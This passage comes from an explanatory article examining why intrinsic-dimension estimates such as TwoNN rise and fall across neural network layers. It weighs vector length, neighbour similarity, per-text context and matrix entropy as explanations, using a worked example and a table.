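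But longer vectors alone cannot raise the ID estimate, because scaling every vector equally leaves the ratios of distances unchanged. The convolutional networks in the paper's appendix are also evidence against length as a general explanation, since their vectors tend to get shorter with depth even though the estimate rises at first.

Cosine similarity is harder to dismiss than they suggest. If all the vectors at a layer have the same length $R$, two vectors with a cosine similarity of $s$ are $R\sqrt{2(1-s)}$ apart. For a point whose first and second neighbours have similarities $s_1$ and $s_2$, the ratio used by TwoNN is

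$$\frac{r_2}{r_1} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s_2}{1-s_1}}$$

The length cancels out, leaving only the similarities. The average similarity over all pairs is a poor measure of the similarity between near neighbours, because 10,000 vectors form about 50 million pairs, and at most 640,000 of these link a vector to one of its 64 nearest neighbours. The similarities between neighbours could change a lot while the overall average stayed flat. Plotting the average for near neighbours alone would show whether they do.

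Differences in length between the vectors at one layer can also affect the estimate. Huang and colleagues generated points from a 70-dimensional Gaussian distribution in a 100-dimensional space and multiplied each point by its own random factor. The standard form of DANCo estimated 22.8 dimensions for these points, and 71.9 after they divided out the factors. An ID profile could therefore rise or fall because a network's layers change how much vector length varies between texts, even if the average length stays the same.

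Adding separate context to each text has a different effect from scaling. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model gives each last-token vector information specific to its prompt and so moves the vectors into different regions. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1. If every text receives its own independent addition, spread over many new directions, the squared distance between any two texts grows by nearly the same amount. Let that amount be 3:

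| | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Ratio | Implied dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distances | 1 | 1.1 | 1.100 | about 10 |
| All distances doubled | 2 | 2.2 | 1.100 | about 10 |
| 3 added to each squared distance | 2 | 2.05 | 1.026 | about 39 |

The last column shows the dimension TwoNN would estimate if this log ratio were typical. The nearest neighbour is equally far away in the last two rows, but only the separate additions raise the estimate. More generally, adding a small-to-moderate amount $q$ to all squared distances multiplies the implied dimension by roughly $1 + q/r^2$, where $r$ is the original distance to the neighbours.

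This explanation is compatible with a rise in finite-distance dimension, because the additions let the cloud vary in new directions. Three points can all be the same distance apart in two dimensions, but four need three dimensions, and 10,000 would need 9,999. Making thousands of points nearly equidistant therefore usually takes many directions.

Distances to the nearest few neighbours can be equal for reasons other than high dimension. *IdEst* (2026) describes a test with evenly spaced points on a helix, a one-dimensional curve. Almost every point has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is 1. Only the two end points contribute to the sum of log ratios, so the TwoNN estimate is about 144 for 200 points and grows with the sample. The problem largely disappears at higher ranks, because on a finely sampled curve the 64th neighbour is twice as far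 away as the 32nd, which implies a dimension of about 1. If a peak came from unusually even spacing between the closest texts, it should shrink at higher ranks.

Schulte and Rügamer prefer matrix entropy, the linear measure of spread, as an alternative to ID. After subtracting the average vector, they found that entropy rose and fell much like the ID estimate in all three language models, and they report a similar match in vision transformers and convolutional networks. A rise in entropy doesn't contradict the theorem, because entropy can rise while the dimension stays the same. For instance, if one direction has a variance of 100 and three others have a variance of 1 each, the dimension is 4 and $e^H$ is about 1.2. Shrinking the large direction to match the others raises $e^H$ to 4 without changing the dimension.

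The similarity between the curves suggests that ID and entropy often respond to the same change, but an ID estimate also contains information that entropy lacks. Ansuini and colleagues' artificial Gaussian cloud had the same entropy as the real one but a far higher estimated ID. They also found that in VGG-16 a linear measure, the number of principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance, followed a similar curve in trained and untrained networks, whereas the distance-based TwoNN estimate had a hump only after training. Reporting entropy beside ID is useful, as Schulte and Rügamer recommend, but entropy cannot replace ID for studying how the points are arranged within their neighbourhoods.

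### Responses so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal. Huang and colleagues accept the theorem and treat their profiles as evidence about geometry and calibration, not the true dimension. Osman and colleagues list the objection among the known problems with ID estimates but do not dispute it. Their account of local and global regimes already treats ID as dependent on the chosen scale.
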